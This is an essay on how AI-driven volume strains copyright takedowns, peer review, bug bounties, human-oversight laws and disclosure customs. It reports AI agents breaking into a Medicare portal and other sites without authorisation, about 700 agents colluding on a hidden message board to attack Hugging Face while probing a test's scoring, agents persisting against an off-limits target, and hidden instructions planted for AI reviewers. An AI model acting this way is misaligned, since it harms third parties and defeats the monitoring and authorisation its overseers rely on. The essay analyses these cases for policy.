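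Google says its teams carefully review valid notices for completeness. At this volume, software must make nearly all the decisions. In 2025 Google removed 54 percent of the reported addresses and took no action on about 3 percent. Another 35 percent were not in its search index, and Google blocked them from appearing there later. Microsoft accepted 99.71 percent of the nearly 255 million addresses that owners reported to Bing in the first half of 2026.

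The best evidence on whether the notices are right comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016). They drew a random sample of more than 1,800 requests from 108 million that an archive had collected over six months of 2013, and had law students compare each one by hand with the material it complained about. All the requests seemed to be automated. One in 25 targeted something plainly different from the work the owner had named, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in the whole collection. Altogether, 28.4 percent of requests raised doubts, including one in 14 that raised a question of fair use.

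A doubtful request may still be valid. A critic at Nova Southeastern University also objected that the sample was mostly notices to Google, so the results may not hold for other companies. Google helped pay for the research, although the three researchers say no funder influenced it.

Automation does not seem to have made notices less accurate. When Urban and Laura Quilter examined 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, most of them written individually, 31 percent raised serious questions about the copyright claim. Karaganis argued in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that human senders are worse on average, and that the problem with automation is that its scale makes "meaningful human review difficult or impossible". The older sample contained about 270 doubtful claims from more than three years, which one lawyer could have sorted out, but a similar error rate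 in 2013 produced about 30 million doubtful claims in six months.

Counter-notices were supposed to catch the mistakes, but the researchers found no use of them in either sample. Companies told the researchers that users seldom object, and a user who does may end up in court against a film studio.

Urban and colleagues also surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online companies and senders of notices. Most of the companies received few notices and still had people read them, and the 1998 procedure worked reasonably well for these companies. Companies that received huge numbers of notices processed them automatically, and some went beyond what the act required by searching for infringing copies themselves. YouTube's Content ID, for example, compares each new video with recordings that owners have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or take its advertising income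 without sending a notice.

According to YouTube, Content ID produced more than 722 million claims in the first half of 2021. Users disputed fewer than 1 percent of them and won 60 percent of those disputes, so at least two million claims were wrong, and nobody knows how many other wrong claims went undisputed.

On the largest platforms, the 1998 copyright rules have broken down and a private system has replaced them, as happened with spam. The new system serves copyright owners better than users, because software can recognise a recording far more reliably than a parody.

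### Papers, grants, bug reports and court filings

A takedown notice is short and follows a formula. With AI, people can also send large numbers of documents that take an expert hours to read.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, examined more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before review. Authors who appeared to have started using AI increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on their field and background. The largest preprint server, arXiv, has responded with limits. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting surveys and opinion papers that had not passed peer review, and in 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as Naito (2026) reports in *Flow-by-Flow*.

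Journals face the same pressure. Gartenberg and colleagues (2026) studied 6,957 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and records, cites this work among the studies that link AI use to more submissions and more pressure on reviewers.

Some reviewers have used AI to write their reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, screened about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and estimated that AI wrote 21 percent of them. The same software classed only about 1 percent of the submitted papers as fully AI-written. If the detector is roughly right, reviewers were far more likely than authors to have AI write the whole text, perhaps because reviews are anonymous and bring little reward.

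In July 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications per lead researcher per year. One researcher had submitted more than 40 in a single round. NIH also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written. The limit is much easier to enforce than the ban, because NIH knows who submitted each application but cannot reliably tell whether AI wrote it.

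Small software projects have fewer people to review reports. Volunteers maintain curl, a free program that transfers data and runs on billions of devices. For years they paid rewards to anyone who reported a security flaw. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, wrote that a report typically occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team, sometimes for hours. In earlier years, more than 15 percent of reports described a real flaw, but in 2025 fewer than 5 percent did, and many of the rest were fluent AI-written descriptions of flaws that did not exist. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

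By April, Stenberg said, false reports had become rarer, but so many good ones were arriving that he spent hours a day on them. Better AI had reduced the wasted work but not the total, because someone still has to understand and fix each real flaw.

In court, the best-known problem is invented precedents. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who collects such decisions from around the world, had listed more than 1,000 by 2026. His list cannot include inventions that nobody noticed. The existing rules plainly cover this conduct, but the other side and the judge have to spend time checking each false citation, which the author can produce with almost no effort.

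Software can check whether a cited case or paper exists, so this problem may have an easy fix, like the depository's. Naito cites a study that found that about one in twenty papers accepted at two large computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Reviewers had missed errors that a database search would have caught. It is harder to check whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, and somebody still has to read the case to do that.

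### Lost time and lost signals

All these submissions leave reviewers less time for each one, and people with less time per item do worse work. The clearest evidence comes from American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application each time they are promoted. Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that after a promotion, the same examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the additional patents were of lower quality on average.

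An institution can protect its reviewers by rejecting more work before it reaches them. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated 100 business journals that could publish only a fixed number of papers. The first academics to use AI benefited, but as submissions rose, editors rejected far more papers without review. Researchers who did not yet have tenure suffered most, because universities would judge them by the publication records of people hired in easier years.

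A separate harm is that reviewers can no longer learn anything about applicants from good writing. Suppose a grant is worth $10,000 and a polished application takes $500 worth of work. A strong candidate with a 20 percent chance of winning expects $2,000 and applies. A weak candidate with a 2 percent chance expects $200 and doesn't. The funder can therefore infer something about an applicant from a polished application before judging the idea. If AI cuts the work to $20, both candidates apply. With 100 strong candidates and 900 weak ones, the funder has ten times as many applications to read and can infer nothing from their polish. Schneier made the same point about free lawsuits.

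There is some evidence that this is happening. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex writing used to go with better papers, but that among AI-assisted papers it went with worse ones. In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before ChatGPT, employers favoured letters tailored to the job, and the effort behind a letter predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. Afterwards, tailored letters became common and much less informative. They estimate that if letters were completely uninformative, employers would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

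Hiring more reviewers helps with lost time but does not restore a submission's value as evidence of what its author thinks of it. A limit on submissions helps a little with both. An NIH applicant who may send only six proposals a year uses up one of the six by sending a weak one, and so has a reason to send only those they think are strong.

### Laws that require human oversight

The European Union's AI Act relies directly on human attention. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its decisions and stop it, and must remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The act requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with suitable training and authority, but it does not specify how many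 decisions one person may oversee.

Naito argues that human review exists in name only once the volume of material persistently exceeds reviewers' capacity. The argument applies where people remain accountable for errors, capacity grows slowly, and anyone can submit. Genuine review is possible only if the total time the items need is no more than the time the reviewers have. Ten reviewers working 30 hours a week each can give half an hour to each of 600 job applications a week. If 6,000 arrive, they have three minutes for each, although the procedure and the signatures look the same.

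If the work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the staff postpones the overload by only ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left before the overload. Naito therefore proposes to cap the amount of material admitted to review and to make applicants wait if they send longer or more submissions. In the paper's own calculations, this delays the overload by a median of three years more than hiring and training alone.

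The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes steady growth, and Naito describes the capacity limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Submissions cannot compound forever if people stop applying once their chances become tiny. The argument also leaves out institutions that control their own caseload. For example, faster software does not bring more patients to a hospital that uses AI to read its patients' scans.

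Article 14 mostly requires people to supervise a system rather than examine every output, so this argument affects it less than it first appears. One exception is systems that identify people at a distance, for example from a camera. With some exemptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. This check becomes a formality if there are more matches than the staff can examine.

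Supervising a system does not have to take more time as its output grows. Someone who checks 1,000 random decisions can estimate a 10 percent error rate to within about two percentage points, whether the system has made 20,000 decisions or 20 million. Urban and colleagues used sampling to study 108 million requests. A sample can show that a system is unreliable, but it identifies few of the people the system has wronged. The others have to notice the error and appeal, and the history of counter-notices suggests that most won't.

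Review can also become nominal because an organisation prefers it that way. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had flagged the claims as not matching a list of approved treatments, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna replied that the process was a simple sorting tool, did not use AI, and helped it pay routine claims faster. The company could have employed more doctors, so the volume of claims did not make proper review impossible. But the case illustrates that a duty of human review may achieve little when the law does not specify how much review is required.

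### Access and AI-assisted reviewing

Some of the additional submissions come from people who were previously shut out by the effort and expense of preparing one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems. A tenant who uses AI to answer an eviction suit adds to the court's work, but courts exist to hear such cases. Polished writing was also an unfair signal of quality, since it partly reflected who could afford an editor or had grown up speaking English. In the study by Kusumegi and colleagues, researchers at Asian institutions increased their output the most.

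This is a good argument against treating every rise in volume as abuse, and for paying for more judges and reviewers. Naito answers that a right to submit something is not a right to have it processed immediately. That may be acceptable for a patent application, but a tenant could be homeless before a hearing takes place. How an institution limits submissions also matters, because a high fee would discourage the poor first, while a cap of six applications a year is the same for everyone.

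The other reply is that AI can help review. Liang and colleagues (2024) compared comments by GPT-4, a model from 2023, with those of human reviewers. At *Nature* journals, about 31 percent of the points GPT-4 raised also appeared in a given human review, while the overlap between two human reviewers of the same paper was 29 percent. In a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI system pointed out vague or mistaken comments to reviewers before authors saw them, and 27 percent of the reviewers who received this feedback revised their reviews.

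Biswas and colleagues (2026) report that in a larger trial at AAAI-26, another AI conference, AI wrote a review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. These reviews gave no scores and supplemented the human ones. In a survey, authors and reviewers rated them above human reviews for technical accuracy. That is impressive for the cost, but a survey of opinions cannot show whether the conference made better decisions.

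An AI that checks other AI could be useful without being right every time. Naito objects that somebody would have to check the checker, but the same could be said of human reviewers, who are far from consistent. When the NeurIPS conference gave some papers to two separate committees in 2021, the committees disagreed about 23 percent of them, and one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

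A more serious objection to AI reviewing is that authors can adapt to it. They can keep revising a draft and running it through an AI model until the review is favorable, which they cannot do with an anonymous human reviewer. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which changing only a paper's presentation improved an AI reviewer's verdict. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Tests on papers written without AI reviewers in mind may therefore overstate how well AI reviewing will work once it is routine.

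## Rules that depend on prompt notice and a responsible person

Many laws punish people who meant to cause harm or were careless, and nearly all of them work better if someone notices the harm quickly. AI agents make it harder to find a person at fault and to notice the harm quickly. An agent can break into a computer that nobody told it to enter, and the company running the agent may not find out for weeks.

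The best-documented case comes from Australia, where an AI agent broke into a government website about six months after the government decided to rely on existing laws.

### Australia's National AI Plan

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, including testing, human control and record-keeping. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing this work until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. The National AI Plan of December 2, 2025 dropped the safeguards and said the government would rely on existing laws, most of them technology-neutral, in areas such as privacy and consumer protection. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and watch for risks that those laws missed.

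In its reply to a Senate inquiry the following April, the Australian Government (2026) again described established laws as "the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. Its computer security advice, *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, followed the same reasoning. It warned departments that AI would speed up the damage from known weaknesses and outdated systems, and told them to apply their existing protections more consistently.

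### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Researchers use this website to look up total figures for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent took both public and non-public data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

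The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information, and according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the data it took is now public. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, makes it possible to break the delay into parts.

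| Period | Days | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by August 12 | Up to 54 | OpenAI was not looking for such cases at first, then had billions of agent runs to search |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email, September 10 | 29 | OpenAI wanted more facts before telling anyone |
| Email to the prime minister's office, September 19 | 9 | Staff checked the inbox once a day and then had to confirm the flaw |
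| Prime minister's office to the public, September 24 | 5 | The government prepared its announcement |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15 and told the country's cyber security agency the same day, but did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. Earlier in September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, who says Altman did not mention the breach.

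The number of agent runs explains part of the first delay. OpenAI began its search only after another incident in July. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models go through about 50 petabytes of records. If all of that were plain text, about 280 million people would need a full working year to read it. No team of people could have checked what the agents were doing, so the human-pace assumption had failed at the detection stage. OpenAI responded by having AI do the checking, but only after the damage had occurred.

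Services Australia's own monitoring had missed the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered it without the email. The missed detection is a weakness in the agency's defences, and a patient human intruder might have gone unnoticed too.

Speed and number do not explain the next 29 days, because OpenAI knew what had happened and could have sent a short warning in August. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts and had since learned that it is better to warn people with partial information.

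OpenAI does not seem to have had a legal duty to tell the Australian government anything. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) mentions new Australian laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours. Such laws are written for an organisation that discovers an intruder in its own systems. In this case OpenAI, whose system had broken in, knew about the intrusion and the victim did not. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to OpenAI from August 12, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. Some existing rules already require people to report accidents they cause, such as the rule that a driver who hits a parked car usually has to leave a name.

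The government's own nine days were mostly ordinary office routine, which did little harm here but could be dangerous in other circumstances. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, points out that the government had weeks to work out where the intrusion had come from and why, whereas leaders in a military crisis might have minutes to decide whether to treat an intrusion by an AI agent as an attack. Alpert also mentions a case at Anthropic in which agents kept attacking another organisation's systems for hours after the company's own logs showed that the target was off limits. A law requiring faster reporting would not have stopped those attacks, because stopping them required a person or program to be reading the logs at the time.

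### Proving that somebody meant it

After the breach became public, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said, "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking." OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had entered government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

For the most obvious federal offence, an Australian prosecutor has to prove that a person intended to gain access to restricted data and knew that the access was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot legally have intent or knowledge. The prosecutor would have to show that OpenAI, or someone working there, had both, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw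 what the agent did.

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company can be guilty of a crime, including because its culture tolerated lawbreaking. But the code attributes an act to a company when an employee, officer or agent performed it. "Agent" here means someone who acts on the company's behalf, and a court would have to stretch the word to include software.

American prosecutors face a similar problem. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation of such incidents to face an extremely high burden, partly because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks.

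A single agent that broke into a single website over several weeks would raise the same question about intent, so the problem doesn't depend on speed or number. It concerns premise 1 of the degree-only argument, that AI performs acts people already performed. The agent did to the website what a human hacker might have done, but the crime of hacking includes a state of mind, which perhaps nobody had in this case.

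The law has other ways to deal with unintended harm. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. American courts have long made the keeper of a wild animal pay for the injuries it causes, even if the keeper was careful. A civil court could treat an AI developer similarly, or ask whether the company took reasonable care. So the gap is mainly in criminal law. It mattered in Australia because the agent had caused so little financial loss that a claim for damages would have had little effect on a company of OpenAI's size.

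### The government's response

On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator and write mandatory standards for AI companies into law. The government also released 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, and accepted all of them. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six planned duties. Companies would have to:

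- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and use
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- notify the government of cyber security incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

The recommendations are more cautious than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third, under which the government would "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The fourth suggests protecting people who report incidents and near misses. Australian law already provides a model for this by limiting how other agencies may use what a company tells the cyber security agency about an attack.

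The eighth recommendation addresses the problem of intent by asking officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an AI model which engages in harmful conduct. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company would be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Nobody would have to prove that a person wanted the agent to break in. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said it should never be possible to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded."

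Australia already has an offence of this kind. Since September 2024, a company has been guilty of a crime if someone working for it bribes a foreign official, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Legislators created that offence for much the same reason, since prosecutors had found it hard to prove what senior managers knew.

The breach was only part of the reason for the change of policy. Albanese had called for a more interventionist approach in July, before his government knew about the agent, and officials were already preparing AI laws for 2027. It is unclear whether the safeguards dropped in 2025 would have prevented the breach. They focused on high-risk uses and general-purpose models, and the agent was an internal system that OpenAI had not released.

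Even so, by November 2026 the government no longer thought existing laws were enough, after about eleven months of maintaining that they were. The new standards are still only plans, and ministers have not said how large the penalties will be. When journalists asked Albanese whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws, he did not answer directly. According to the Guardian, OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach.

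### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

The July incident that prompted OpenAI's search was far larger. During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

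The number of agents mattered here, as it had not in Australia. Someone who wanted 700 people to join a break-in would have to recruit them, and one of them would probably warn the victim or the police. Criminal law benefits from this difficulty, although it isn't written into the law. OpenAI's agents were already running and could join as soon as they read the messages. A supervisor could follow a few human testers but not 1,200 agents, so hiring a few more supervisors would probably have made little difference.

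The number of agents hardly matters to a court, though, because one company ran them all. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the state's claim that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit relies on duties OpenAI already had, and the state does not need to show that anyone at the company wanted the agents to attack.

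The growing number of incidents partly supports the case for existing rules, because it makes it easier for courts to decide what a careful person would have foreseen, as they have done for centuries. In June 2026 a company might have argued that nobody expected an agent researching health spending to break into a website. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models hacked three organisations during testing. A company whose agents do the same next year will find it hard to argue that nobody expected it.

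The suit also shows a gap in existing rules. California filed it four months after the attack, and its outcome is still unknown. A win for the state would give OpenAI and its competitors a stronger reason to supervise their agents, but not a method for watching 1,200 at once. Unlike in the Medicare case, slow notice was not the main problem, because OpenAI disclosed the incident the same month.

### Ninety days to fix a flaw

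Most of software security's rules about notice are customs rather than laws. Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details only once the fix is available. The finder waits because criminals could use the details before anyone had repaired the flaw, but still plans to publish because the maker might otherwise never fix it.

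The usual compromise is a 90-day deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted it in 2014, and many researchers now follow it. If the maker has not fixed the flaw after 90 days, the team normally publishes it anyway. The deadline is only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Since 2021, when a fix arrives on time, the team has also waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

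These periods rest on assumptions about how fast people work, one of which is that hardly anyone else will find the same flaw within 90 days. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often someone else does. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* found that outsiders had discovered about 5.7 percent of a collection of secret flaws after a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris's *Taking Stock* put the yearly figure at 15 to 20 percent. If the rate is constant, the chance over 90 days is about 1 to 5 percent, which most makers would probably accept. If AI made independent discovery ten times as frequent, the chance would be between 13 and 42 percent.

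The deadline also assumes that a maker won't receive more reports at once than it can handle. A team that fixes two flaws every working day can fix about 128 in 90 days. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found 271 flaws that were fixed in a single release (cited in Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). This was about ten times as many as earlier AI-assisted efforts had found, though none belonged to a new class of flaw. Mozilla had the staff to repair them, but a small volunteer project may not, especially if false reports are already taking up its time.

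Finally, users need time to install a fix before attackers learn to exploit the flaw, and they may now have less. On June 22, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for cyber security, issued a warning with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, three days after a breach that it did not yet know about. The warning, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), says that AI is shortening the time between a flaw's discovery and its use by attackers, and that assumptions about risk can become outdated in months. Two weeks later, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) told large organisations to expect attackers who could be ready within hours and strike many victims at once.

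The first big test came in October. Security researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, and reported two critical flaws to its maintainers. Word leaked before the fixes were ready, and the maintainers hurried them out on October 21. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could install the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and several Australian government websites went offline while staff repaired them.

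*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) found that by October 26 attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. Five days is too short to prove that the danger had passed. Still, the result compares well with some emergencies from before current AI. In December 2021, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library, on a large scale within days of its disclosure.

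AI contributed to the PHP emergency by finding the flaws, and fear of AI-assisted attacks made the response more urgent. But the immediate cause of the rush was a leak, which could have happened at any time in the history of software. In 2014, two teams independently found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for two years, and its disclosure was also rushed. The PHP flaws existed before anyone used AI to look for them, and website owners were better off because researchers found them before criminals did.

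The 90-day disclosure custom is under strain, but there is little evidence yet that it has failed. Researchers could shorten the deadline for dangerous flaws, as Project Zero already does when attacks are under way. AI could also help maintainers write and test fixes. A one-week deadline would help less if website owners still took a month to install the fixes.

### Gaps a legislature can fill

A defender of existing rules could accept nearly everything in these cases and still argue that a missing duty to report is a gap in coverage rather than a qualitative break. Legislatures fill such gaps all the time, and the bribery offence and the 72-hour rule provide models. The industry may not resist much, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. On this view, Australia's change of course was ordinary lawmaking. The government relied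 on old rules until an incident exposed a gap, then began filling it before anyone had suffered serious harm.

This is a good account of the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and told nobody in the government. It also works fairly well for intent, provided that courts can decide what counts as a reasonable step to control an AI agent. It explains less about the 54 days before that. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason not to search its records, since it only has to report what it finds. A legislature could require companies to search, but for a developer with billions of agent runs, only other AI systems can do this, so the law would depend on how reliable those systems are.

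A reporting duty can also be worded so narrowly that it leaves out most incidents. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and risks of catastrophe, so a breach like the one at Medicare would probably not count. A broader definition would catch more near misses but also produce more reports, and an agency that reads its inbox once a day would need more people to handle them. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan.

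The Medicare case was also unusually easy in one respect, because a large company had run the agent, kept records of what it did and eventually written to the victim. Kwon warned the inquiry that other people might use agents to do such things on purpose. Someone who runs a downloaded model on rented computers has no reason to report a break-in, and a reporting deadline or a failure-to-prevent offence is little use against a person nobody can identify.

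## Whether institutions can adapt in time

Premise 4 of the degree-only argument is that ordinary adaptation will repair overloaded institutions in time. Some repairs worked at least partly in share trading, spam control and scientific publishing, so the doubtful part of the premise is whether repairs will come soon enough.

Most of the repairs use one or more of four methods: automating enforcement, adding delay or cost, placing duties on chokepoints, and regulating totals instead of single acts. The price bands introduced after the Flash Crash combine the first three, since they are automatic rules that can delay trading and regulators imposed them through a few licensed exchanges. None of the four methods relies on hiring more people to do the same work.

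### Automating enforcement

Spam filters, speed cameras and YouTube's Content ID all let a machine apply the rule, so detection, and often judgment too, again happens roughly as fast as the acts themselves.

Legislators wrote most laws expecting enforcement to be expensive. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) recall an experiment in which they calculated that a system measuring a car's speed continuously could issue a typical driver more than 500 speeding tickets on a one-hour commute. The route had at most two police cars on any given day, and often none.

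The number is so high because nobody had needed to settle whether a driver who stays above the limit for ten minutes has legally committed one offence or a new one at every measurement. The question doesn't come up when an officer stops the car and writes one ticket, but someone who programs a camera has to answer it.

Hartzog and colleagues divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that anyone who automates one stage should keep people, and some slowness, in another. If cameras do the surveillance, a person should review what they flag. If a computer decides who is guilty, a person should check the decision, and if it also mails the fines, a person should hear the appeals. People can consider things the sensors miss. The researchers would even leave some room for evasion, because lawbreaking has sometimes helped change bad laws.

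In effect, they want to restore the old limit on enforcement by keeping human review as a bottleneck. At one minute per ticket, a reviewer would need more than eight hours to check the tickets from one hour of one person's driving, so the police would have to choose which tickets to pursue. This works only if the reviewer checks each ticket carefully. People tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a fault, and doctors at Cigna spent about a second on each check.

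Keeping human discretion also has a drawback, which Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge. Police officers have used traffic stops to single out members of racial minorities. When a camera tickets every speeder, no officer chooses whom to stop. Cities may decide on the basis of revenue anyway. Philadelphia collected $17 million in fines from red-light cameras in 2013, and a city that earns that much has little reason to slow the system down.

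### Adding delay or cost

Engineers sometimes make a system slower or more expensive than it needs to be to protect something like fairness or trust. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects examples. The best known is the stock exchange IEX, which sends every order through 38 miles of coiled cable to delay it by 350 millionths of a second. A few lines of software would have been much cheaper, but a programmer could quietly change them. The cable sits in a box that an inspector can look at, and no order can reach the exchange without going through the cable.

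The iPhone's passcode lock shows how precisely a designer can target a delay. According to Ohm and Frankle, the phone allowed four wrong guesses without any wait, then imposed waits of one, five, 15, 15 and 60 minutes after successive wrong guesses. An owner who mistypes twice doesn't have to wait, while a thief who makes nine wrong guesses has to wait 96 minutes in total. Apple's engineers can adjust the waits if they are too harsh or too lenient, but they can't make them perfect, because some owners will enter the wrong passcode seven times and some thieves will guess the right one on the fifth try.

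Ohm and Frankle also discuss a 1992 proposal by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor to make a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each email. If the puzzle took ten seconds, someone who writes 20 emails a day would not notice. The pharmacy campaign that researchers observed on the Storm botnet had almost 350 million addresses on its lists, so sending one message to each would have taken about 110 years of computing.

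However, Storm ran on other people's computers. Twenty thousand hijacked machines could have solved the puzzles in about two days, with their owners paying for the electricity. A charity with 500,000 subscribers and one computer would have needed 58 days to send a newsletter. A burden deters only the people who bear it, and it can fall more heavily on honest bulk senders than on criminals.

Ohm and Frankle want regulators to require delays, perhaps of minutes or hours. They call the idea "a server on Mars" and suggest it for facial recognition, among other uses. A delay helps most where honest users can wait and abusers cannot. In a bank run, a delay would most hurt customers who need their money.

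### Chokepoints and totals

Requiring a few intermediaries to act can make detection or punishment possible again when offenders are hidden or abroad. Payment banks cut off some sellers who advertised through spam, and telephone companies stopped most car warranty calls after one order from the FCC. But this approach leaves a private company to decide who has broken the rules, and a company that faces penalties for letting bad messages through has a reason to block too many.

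The few companies that build the most capable AI models are a possible chokepoint for regulators. Some people want to keep their number small by requiring licences or forbidding developers to publish their models for anyone to download. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so the limits would need ever harsher enforcement. They also argue that if the limits worked, many products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws, much as computers running Microsoft Windows shared vulnerabilities to worms in the 2000s.

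Regulating totals means limiting a number or a rate without judging each item. Examples include the National Institutes of Health's cap of six applications a year and Google's ceiling on complaints about bulk senders. Such limits bring the volume that arrives back within what reviewers can handle.

An authority that limits submissions per person must know who each person is. Someone using a thousand names can evade a cap of six, so caps suit grant applications far better than anonymous public comments. Caps can also shut out people with good reasons to submit a lot, and they don't stop a serious fraud that takes only one submission.

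### How long the repairs took

The years in this table run from the first clear failure to when the main repair came into use or, for junk email, began to show results.

| Case | First clear failure | Main repair | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street's paperwork | 1968 | Depository Trust Company, 1973 | 5 |
| Junk email | 1994 | Filters and pressure on payment banks, with spam's share falling from about 2012 | 18 |
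| Forged email senders | 2004 | Large mail providers require authentication, 2024 | 20 |
| Sudden collapses in share prices | 2010 | Price bands, 2013 | 3 |
| No single record of share orders | 2010 | Consolidated Audit Trail, 2020 | 10 |
| Car warranty robocalls | 2021 | FCC order to telephone companies, 2022 | 1 |
| Other robocalls | 2019 or earlier | None that has clearly reduced the total | At least 7 so far |
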